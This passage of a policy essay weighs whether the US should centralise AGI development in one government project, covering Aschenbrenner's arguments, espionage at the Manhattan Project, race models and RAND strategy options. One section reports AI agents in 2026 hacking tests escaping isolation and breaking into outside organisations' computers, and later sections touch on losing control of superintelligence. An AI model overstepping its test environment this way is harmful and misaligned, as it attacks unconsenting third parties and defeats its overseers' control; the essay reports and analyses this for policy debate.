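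The last feature would limit how far AI systems could speed up the project's own research. If they made development 30 times as fast, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review, so a team of 50 reviewers might have to grow to 1,500 or more. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up, along with a list of safety research for the AI systems to do once they are good enough.

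### What remains untested

No government has tried these seven features together, and success elsewhere may not carry over. A Toyota worker can see a badly fitted door, whereas an AI engineer may have only a strange test result. Some government employees have suffered retaliation for using official dissent channels, even though most agencies forbid such retaliation. American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which might be hard to prove when experts still dispute the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

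The safety case is the least proven part. The NRC can ask a reactor designer to show that a major core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, because engineers know a lot about how pumps and valves fail. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI system more capable than its developers. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a convincing case may be impossible before such a system exists, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

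In many models of competition, each developer cuts safety to keep up with the others. A single project would avoid this problem between companies, but it would still have foreign rivals. NASA stopped because three people had died, but an AGI project might have to stop for months because of a disputed forecast, while its leaders believed that a rival was close behind. None of the historical programmes faced that choice, so they offer little evidence about whether a government would accept the delay.

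## The argument for one government-led project

Supporters of a government-led AGI project usually admit that governments sometimes handle dangerous technology badly, but they think private companies would do worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in "IV. The Project", part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and predicted that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He also predicted that the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

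In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) quotes a clause that would let the executive branch sign broad, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, much as the original Manhattan Project had received one in 1942.

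The Commission's programme would be a mobilisation, but it would become a centralised AGI project only if the government also merged the companies or replaced them. Aschenbrenner wants the merger as well. The full argument for it has six premises:

1. Advanced AI could decide a country's security or cause mass harm.
2. Private companies would not bear most of the cost of that harm.
3. Companies cannot protect the technology from theft by a determined foreign state.
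4. Fewer projects would mean less pressure to cut corners on safety.
5. A government is a more legitimate controller than a chief executive.
6. A government is able to run the project.

The conclusion that the state should lead a single project depends on nearly all of these premises. Someone who accepted only that AI is dangerous and companies are careless could support strict regulation instead.

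### Events since 2024

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the predictions with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions had come true or were on course, unlike most of the political ones. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a joint programme. The United States had also loosened its export controls. Some of the deadlines fall in 2027 or 2028, so these results are provisional.

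Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking into important systems, to change the mood in Washington. That forecast has held up better. AI agents did break into real organisations in the summer of 2026, and in October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump, mossa strategica*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, likens this to Roosevelt's decision in 1942 to put the army in charge of building the bomb, and notes that it leaves Congress out for now. But Clayton has not yet been asked to build AGI. In early October 2026 the leading American developers were still separate private companies, and the safety accord they had signed at the White House was voluntary.

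### Military technology in private hands

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, grants that AGI is coming and that military competition will depend on it, but denies that the state therefore has to take over. Militaries also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for any of them. A B-2 bomber is secure even though anyone can buy power and study jet engines, because the government only has to protect the last few steps of production. The state oversees an unusually large share of the supply chain for nuclear weapons.

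Aschenbrenner does not insist on nationalisation, and suggests that the Pentagon could work with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing developed the B-29 bomber during the Second World War in a programme that cost more than the atomic bomb, and later used what it had learned from military aircraft to build the 707 airliner. But a defence contractor does not decide when to use its product, and companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a complete one. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his project would leave far more in private hands than that, although he would reserve the military uses of superintelligence for the government.

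The disagreement is mostly about whether a trained AGI model would be more like electricity or a finished bomb. In 2024, some evidence supported the electricity comparison. GPT-4 solved only about 2% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks, while Devin, a product that added software around a language model, solved 14–23%. If most of the value came from what users added, an army could buy the same model as everyone else and keep its additions secret.

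Developers have since trained much more of this ability into the models, so less is left to add in a secret final step. An army would still need its own data, sensors and weapons to turn a general model into military power, but a criminal who wanted to hack a hospital might need only the model. The contracting reply therefore addresses the concern about military advantage fairly well, and the concern about mass harm less well.

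Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how to respond. Researchers at AI Futures predicted that the present race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their plan, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* argues for close ties between the US government and private developers, but warns that government overreach would slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less.

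### Accidents that other people pay for

A company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it does. A precaution that lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one in a thousand is worth $20 billion to society, but only about $1 billion to a company worth $1 trillion. Customers and employees may push the company to do more, and the biggest developers employ many safety researchers, but no developer has a commercial reason to spend the full $20 billion.

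The incidents of summer 2026 happened despite such incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that, during hacking tests that should have stayed isolated, their AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations that had not agreed to take part. Both companies paused some of their work, which suggests that they took the failures seriously, but only after outsiders had been attacked.

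These incidents are evidence against the companies' competence, but weaker evidence that a government would have done better. A national project would probably hire many of the same engineers to test similar models with similar methods. It might also tell the public less. In the OpenAI case, the victim, Hugging Face, announced the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, and outside researchers later investigated and published their findings. By contrast, residents near the government's plutonium plant at Hanford waited about four decades to learn what it had released.

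Regulation could have dealt with this type of failure about as well as public ownership. Inspectors can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, and a regulator can require companies to report a breach within days or suspend their permission to run such tests. A state also needs to be able to monitor its own AI industry to prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement, which is why RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* recommends licensing, facility audits, registers of computing power and incident reporting.

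Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems quickly build better versions of themselves. He thinks making decisions during it would be more like fighting a war than setting a safety standard. He imagines officials getting ambiguous safety test results on a new system just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current one, and having only days to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months.

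Regulators can act quickly if the law allows it, as they did over Janssen's Covid vaccine. But they generally can't move a company's best engineers onto a safety problem, or make one company slow down because another has found something alarming. Unified command would be a real advantage if an intelligence explosion happened at the speed Aschenbrenner describes, though nothing that happened in 2026 required it.

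Regulation also needs political support, and Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much. This is a fair reason to doubt that good rules are coming, but a government unwilling to write safety rules for private companies may not want them in its own project either.

### What Soviet spies took

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone might justify a national project. The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has a working model. He argues that a private company could not stop a foreign intelligence service that made stealing the weights its top priority, and would need the government's help to vet staff, watch for spies and guard data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which followed a year's work on how to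 secure a national project, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. It also warns that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

The Manhattan Project had most of the protections that Aschenbrenner recommends, but Soviet spies still got the design of the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had joined the British team, passed on details of gaseous diffusion and then went to Los Alamos. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, had volunteered to spy for the Soviets in autumn 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, supplied sketches of the moulds for the explosive lenses. George Koval, a trained Soviet agent whom the US Army had drafted without knowing he was one, worked at Oak Ridge and then at a laboratory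 in Ohio that made material for the bomb's trigger.

Vice-President Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945. Moscow had known about the Allied work since 1941. American investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb. The CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme only one or two years, because it still had to find uranium and build its own reactors and factories.

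Stealing an AI model would save a thief more work than espionage saved the Soviets. They got instructions and still had to make the bomb, but a stolen model needs only suitable chips to run on. The risk of theft is therefore an even better reason for strong security in AI than it was in 1943. However, a guarded perimeter does little against trusted employees. The spies Fuchs and Hall were authorised to work at Los Alamos, and the open discussion that helped their colleagues solve problems also helped them spy.

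None of this shows that private companies would have kept the secret better. A simple calculation gives the case for having fewer targets. Suppose that four companies have equally good models and each has a 20% chance a year of losing its model to a foreign state. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

A single project with the same level of security would have a 20% chance of being successfully attacked. Merging the companies is therefore safer unless the merged project's greater value to attackers makes an attack about three times as likely to succeed. The advantage is smaller if the companies share weaknesses, because the same attack might work on all four or on none.

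*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that a single project would probably be harder to steal from than several, since it would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government security. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project could even be more exposed than the separate companies, because it would employ more people and occupy more buildings.

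Hadshar and Davidson cannot tell how these effects balance for China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying to steal models. They are more confident that one project would keep models away from weaker thieves, such as criminals and smaller states. But they think the US government could also protect several companies, either by providing the security itself or by setting a high standard and leaving the companies to meet it, since they would have a great deal of money at stake if they failed.

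Sabotage is a threat as well as theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals could fairly easily sabotage an AI project that frightened them, by hacking it or attacking its data centres. A country that had put all its AGI research into one organisation would have more to lose from such an attack.

### Racing with one project

A merger would remove the commercial pressure to release systems before testing is finished, but Hadshar and Davidson expect the gain to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside a large project may still compete, as groups in any big organisation do. Regulation could also ease the pressure without a merger, by slowing several companies at once. And some competition is good for safety, since companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and try to win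 customers who want a reliable product. That last incentive works only if customers can tell which system is safer.

The effect on China is harder to predict. A larger American lead could reduce racing, because a country that is well ahead has time to stop and fix problems. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, similarly recommends building a lead over China, then using it to put safety first. Combining the companies' computers would give the largest project a one-off increase in computing power, which might lengthen the lead.

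But Hadshar and Davidson list several reasons the lead might not grow. China could merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. The American project might become bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas, or China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A project that Congress had funded to beat China would also face political pressure to use its lead to go faster. They conclude that centralising could make racing with China better or worse.

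### Legitimacy and ability

Aschenbrenner compares private control of superintelligence to giving a chief executive command of nuclear weapons. Democratic governments control armies through constitutions, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, and these arrangements have lasted for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test, presumably meaning November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week.

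This is a good argument for public authority over AI, but that authority doesn't require a government-run project. Elected governments regulate airlines and banks without owning them, and a law that stops a private company from training a dangerous model has the same democratic backing as an order to a government laboratory.

A single project might also weaken the checks that make a government legitimate. Hadshar and Davidson give three reasons to expect such a project to concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing or an incentive to expose it. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply. And the project would work more closely with the president, who can give much more attention to one AI developer than to six.

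Careful design could limit all of this. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Congress could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies, and could require it to publish what its systems can do. But a government can reverse its own policies, as Hadshar and Davidson point out. A company facing competitors, by contrast, has to keep selling good products whether or not its managers want to.

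The premise that the government could run such a project well has the least support, even among people who want one. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, and says he is not confident that it would manage the safety problems well. He recalls that Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 from the Uranium Committee for his early work on a chain reaction, and waited months for it. He claims only that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse.

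The record of other programmes partly supports him. The same government that ignored the MAUD report under Briggs built the bomb under Groves, and its naval reactors have a far better safety record than its plutonium plants. But the knowledge needed for the bomb was mostly in universities, whereas Segal notes that the ability to develop advanced AI models and the understanding of their strengths and weaknesses lie mainly with companies. A government AGI project would have to use those companies or hire away their staff, and officials would need enough expertise to judge the work, which Britain's health department lacked in the 1970s.

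### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad", and say that no one should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good. They expect centralizing to make power much more concentrated, and have seen no plan that would reliably contain that power. They expect the benefits to be rather small, because they think China would respond, regulation could reduce racing between American companies, and the government could keep several companies secure.

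Hadshar and Davidson also say they would change their minds if only a single project could achieve good enough security, if regulating several companies turned out to be politically impossible, if China lacked the chips to respond to an American merger, or if someone designed a project with much stronger limits on its power. The balance also depends on how one ranks the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many researchers do, so they give more weight to the danger that a small group seizes control. A reader who thinks AI itself is much more dangerous could accept the rest of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

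The events of 2026 have weakened one part of Hadshar and Davidson's case. They assumed that the government would be able and willing to regulate and protect several companies, yet the main federal response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary accord. This makes both a future with several companies and a national project look less safe than they did in 2024, since Hadshar and Davidson expect good versions of both to depend on a competent government. They also think the gap between a good version and a bad one matters more than the number of projects.

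They therefore favour designs that combine features of both. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but have to get a public body's approval before training a much more capable system. Either design would put a public check at the most dangerous stage and leave most of the industry competitive.

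Aschenbrenner responds to all such comparisons by arguing that some kind of government project is inevitable, so people should work on making it a good one. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but there is room for a second as long as total revenue is more than twice the cost of training a leading model. If training cost $100 billion and the market were worth $250 billion a year, two companies could split it and each have $25 billion left. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly.

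A more serious possibility is that one company automates its research, pulls far ahead and ends up with all the power anyway. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could prevent this by supervising the company closely and making it sell cheap access to its models. The government could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power behind its best one. These rules are demanding, and a government would have to impose them before the company became powerful enough to ignore them.

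### Can the decision wait?

A government that can't tell whether centralising would help may not have to decide yet. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (September 2026) recommends what it calls "Freedom of Action". According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), this means the United States should spend money now to keep its choices open, because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will go. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in whether the government takes over AI companies.

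The RAND strategy compares seven approaches. In the table, the first two columns follow Clark's summary and the last is the author's judgement.

| Approach | What the United States would do | Does it need one American AGI project? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts | Probably |
| Co-Development | Lead a consortium, including China, with pooled computing power | It needs one project, but an international one |
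| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, independent tests, gradual release and incident reports | No |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set thresholds, with ways to check it | No |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | No |
| Continuity of Society | Build protected settlements that could survive if everything else failed | No |
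| Acceleration | Trust markets and competition to produce safety along the way | No |

A government that merged its AI companies today would be betting on Dominance, or on a joint project with China, which has not agreed to one. According to Clark, RAND's case for acting alone depends on whether one country can gain a decisive lead and whether the United States could keep it. The choice among the other approaches depends on how near the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree on limits, and whether technology controls can stop countries that refuse. More evidence on some of these questions should be available within a few years.

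In the meantime, RAND proposes work that would be useful under most of the seven approaches: safety research, better knowledge of who has computing power and how they use it, technology for verifying agreements, expert regulators, and plans for emergencies. Two earlier RAND papers had moved in this direction. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn a polarised argument into work on a global security architecture that different camps could support. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes avoiding disaster during the AGI race and leaving decision-makers as many long-term options as possible, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

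Waiting costs something, and a short calculation by the author shows how much cost is acceptable. Let p be the chance that a single project is the right choice, B the benefit if it is, and C the loss if it isn't. Waiting reveals the answer but costs a share d of the benefit, plus K for preparations. The expected values are:

commit now = p × B − (1 − p) × C

wait = p × (1 − d) × B − K

Suppose that p is 60%, B and C are both 100, and K is 5. Committing now is worth 20. If waiting reduces the benefit by 30%, waiting is worth 37, and it remains the better choice until the loss reaches about 58%. The true limit is lower because evidence will rarely settle the matter completely. The calculation also assumes that a merger would be hard to undo, which seems likely after the companies had combined their staff, computers and secrets.

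Aschenbrenner would say that waiting loses almost everything. If the government steps in only during an intelligence explosion, it will have no time to secure the laboratories, prepare officials or turn rival companies into one working organisation, and foreign spies may already have the weights. This is the best argument against delay, but it applies to some tasks much more than others. Congress could draft emergency powers, and agencies could clear staff and prepare contracts, without merging the companies. Security is more urgent, because nobody can take back a stolen model. The government could start protecting the existing companies now, and that work would still be useful if it later merged them.

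## Whether a national project wins, starts or worsens a race

The main reason given for not waiting is usually a race with China. A national project would help only if China is really racing, the project would keep the United States ahead, and the United States would use its lead to make AI safer. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Is the rival racing?

The physicists who pressed Roosevelt for a bomb programme in 1939 had good reasons to fear Germany. A German chemist had discovered fission, Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists still worked there, and the German war office had already started a secret nuclear project. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme. Albert Speer and the physicists advising him expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and labour for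 other weapons. The United States began its crash programme three months after that decision, when General Groves took over the American project.

The Allies could perhaps have found this out. Ord is puzzled that they did so little spying on the German programme before D-Day, given how much effort they put into sabotaging it. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no bomb to deter. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to resign on learning this.

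The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when it overestimated the Soviet missile force. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, a committee advising President Eisenhower warned of a "missile gap", and the Air Force and CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, so the United States hurried to build more missiles. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate cut the Soviet total to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later put it at four missiles, compared with about 40 American ones.

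Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and partly for that reason built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

These examples don't show that fear of a rival is usually mistaken, because people remember them for the mistake. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals, as the CIA did when it predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come about four years later than it did.

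The Allies also had a strong case for starting the Manhattan Project. In 1941 they couldn't know what Germany would decide the following year, and even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb probably justified spending $2 billion to guard against it. But that doesn't justify doing so little to check on Germany, or explain why almost nobody reconsidered the project in late 1944. By then it had factories, a huge staff and new purposes, including the defeat of Japan. A government that starts a programme out of fear of a rival should pay for intelligence on the rival at the same time, and decide in advance what news would make it stop.

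### What China is doing

The best public evidence of Chinese mobilisation concerns chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. In May 2024 China created the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), mostly from the government and state banks. Spent over five years, that would be about 0.05% of Chinese GDP a year, half the minimum suggested earlier for a mobilisation programme. Local subsidies and cheap loans add to the total, however.

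In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Factories use these machines to make the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Former ASML engineers had worked on the prototype, and Huawei coordinated a network of firms and state institutes. People who knew the project called it China's version of the Manhattan Project. The machine could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

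The comparison fits better than most because the state directs the work, the goal is easy to check and the project pools scarce specialists in a hurry, although its cost is unknown. But the Chinese government would want this machine even if it had no interest in AGI, because the country's carmakers, phone companies and armed forces all need chips. American export controls have also made the programme more urgent, so China's mobilisation is partly a response to American policy.

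There is much less evidence of a Chinese state project to build AGI, though some Chinese companies openly pursue AGI. DeepSeek's founder has named it as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of building superintelligence, and the company announced in 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, by contrast, is mainly about getting industry, public services and households to use AI, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030.

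A secret project is possible, but Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that one would at least have started persistent rumours, because AI researchers around the world know each other's work. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were building a bomb when the names of prominent scientists vanished from the journals. If leading Chinese researchers stopped publishing, or large purchases of chips and power had no visible user, that would be a similar warning. Neither sign would be conclusive, because companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons.

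On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI and mobilising for chips, but it hasn't visibly begun a state sprint to AGI. An American project might prompt it to start one.

### Would a project keep the lead?

In the early 1940s nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would take a few years or several decades. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which everyone pays their bid and only the winner gets anything. A government that spends heavily but falls short of a bomb loses everything it spent, so most governments hold back. Proof that a bomb is feasible removes much of this risk. Ord therefore counts feasibility among the most important atomic secrets, even though it is only a yes-or-no fact.

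The Soviet Union expanded its small nuclear programme after spies reported in early 1942 that other countries were working on a bomb, and expanded it much further after Hiroshima. The United States could not use the bomb without revealing that it existed. Three days after Nagasaki, it also published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had enriched uranium and made plutonium. Groves wanted the report to draw a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The first printing included a sentence about a problem that can shut down a reactor, but the second omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two and realised that the missing sentence was important.

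Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear powers.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 (bought from the US) | 1985 | 1971 |

The American lead over the Soviet Union appears to shrink from four years for the atomic bomb to one for the hydrogen bomb, but the later dates depend on definitions. The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955. The Soviets made the first successful flight of an intercontinental missile, in August 1957. The longest American lead was in the atomic bomb, which the United States developed in a secret wartime mobilisation while the Soviet Union was fighting for survival on its own territory.

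An AI project that used its results would have trouble hiding that they were possible. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and its weights. DeepSeek already had its own research under way, but it helps to know that a method can work before paying to develop it.

Founding a national project might also signal that a government believes AGI is within reach. Levin and Maas list a sudden nationalistic turn in a government's AI policy among the signs that it believes the field has reached the "runway", the point at which money could buy AGI within a few years. They think cooperation looks easier than it is while AGI seems distant, because a country that breaks an agreement would gain only modest things, such as better hacking tools. Once governments believe the field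 has reached the runway, cheating might bring lasting dominance. Each government would also reason that its rival can sprint for AGI too, and might start first even without being sure that AGI is close. On this account, an agreement that works well for years could collapse within months.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

A country with a two-year lead could in principle spend two years on safety and still finish level. Ord doubts that a project could count on this. He expects the key ideas of a project as secure as Los Alamos to leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. That would leave too little time to postpone safety research until the end, so it would have to proceed alongside the rest of the work.

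Even a team with a secure lead might not use it to improve safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

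Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity reduce safety. A larger μ, which means skill matters more relative to cutting corners, increases it. The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when one feature at a time differs from a basic race between two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1.

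| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic race | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters half as much (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, when all the teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. A lead of 0.3 gives 30% safety when e is 1 and 60% when e is 0.5. Halving the enmity therefore increases safety as much as doubling the lead does.

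Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can be dangerous, because a team that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that teams that learn about each other may instead find that they are far apart, in which case they compete less. Sharing information is more dangerous than keeping it private only if a small advantage makes victory very likely. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, because the highest score always wins. Better intelligence on China would therefore be harmful only if a slight lead in AI were decisive.

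Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are less optimistic about leads. In their model, two states decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not gamble while it is behind. But a fairly capable state that trails a bitter enemy cuts corners for a chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. A project that turned a small American lead into a moderate one could therefore make China more reckless, and only a very large lead would make the gamble hopeless.

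They also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state has a powerful version of some technology with a 40% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker version with a 5% chance, so it uses the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 15%. If the state switches to it, the risk triples. The state would be safer than it was at the start only if further research brought the risk below 5%. This supports tightening safety rules as the technology improves, but it is a weak argument against doing the research.

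*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but choosing it repeatedly increased the risk to the player's own winnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose it more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. This fits Stafford and colleagues' account of laggards, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and governments whose choices endanger everyone may behave differently from volunteers risking only their own winnings.

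### The Manhattan Trap

These models assume that a race exists. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether a government that believed the usual case for racing would want to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

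A decisive advantage would have to include the power to stop another country's nuclear retaliation. China and Russia would then have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. If they didn't understand what superintelligence meant, they would neither attack nor race. The United States could try to hide its progress, but that would be very difficult for a project that used as much electricity as a large city. Rivals might also hold off attacking because they expected to win, but they would expect that only in a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

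Security that stops rivals from stealing the project's work makes it harder for them to keep up, but it also gives them more reason to use force. In one war game about an AI race, the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

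The same assumptions make losing control of the system more dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman also think the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, because rivals would have time to respond to gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If people did manage to control it, they would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country.

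Levin and Maas treat a sprint for AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They give both states a value of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint the best choice in every case, so they must have listed the two players the other way round.)

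The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much trust is necessary. Let q be the chance that the other state holds back, and W the value of racing alone. Holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth Wq + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if:

q > 1 ÷ (11 − W)

If W, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, is 2, a state does better to hold back as long as there is an 11% chance that the rival will too. That chance has to be above 50% if W is 9. If W is 10 or more, racing is the better choice however likely the rival is to hold back, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the disagreement is therefore about W. Aschenbrenner would put it high because he expects a democratic victory to protect freedom for a long time. Katzke and Futerman put it low because a state racing alone would still face war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

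Katzke and Futerman argue convincingly that anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive should also expect rivals to react violently. The argument is weaker for people who expect AI to bring large but gradual military gains. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that the United States can keep seeking a general technological lead over China without racing for superintelligence.

Mutual restraint also requires each side to know what the other is doing. In Katzke and Futerman's example, America thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. A government that cared only about survival would build it. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, it would hold back. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian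 AI. This is doubtful, since the data centres that serve ordinary customers can also train new models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop a bid for superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with top researchers in a desert compound, would be easy to see by satellite and to attack. They point out that many of those researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

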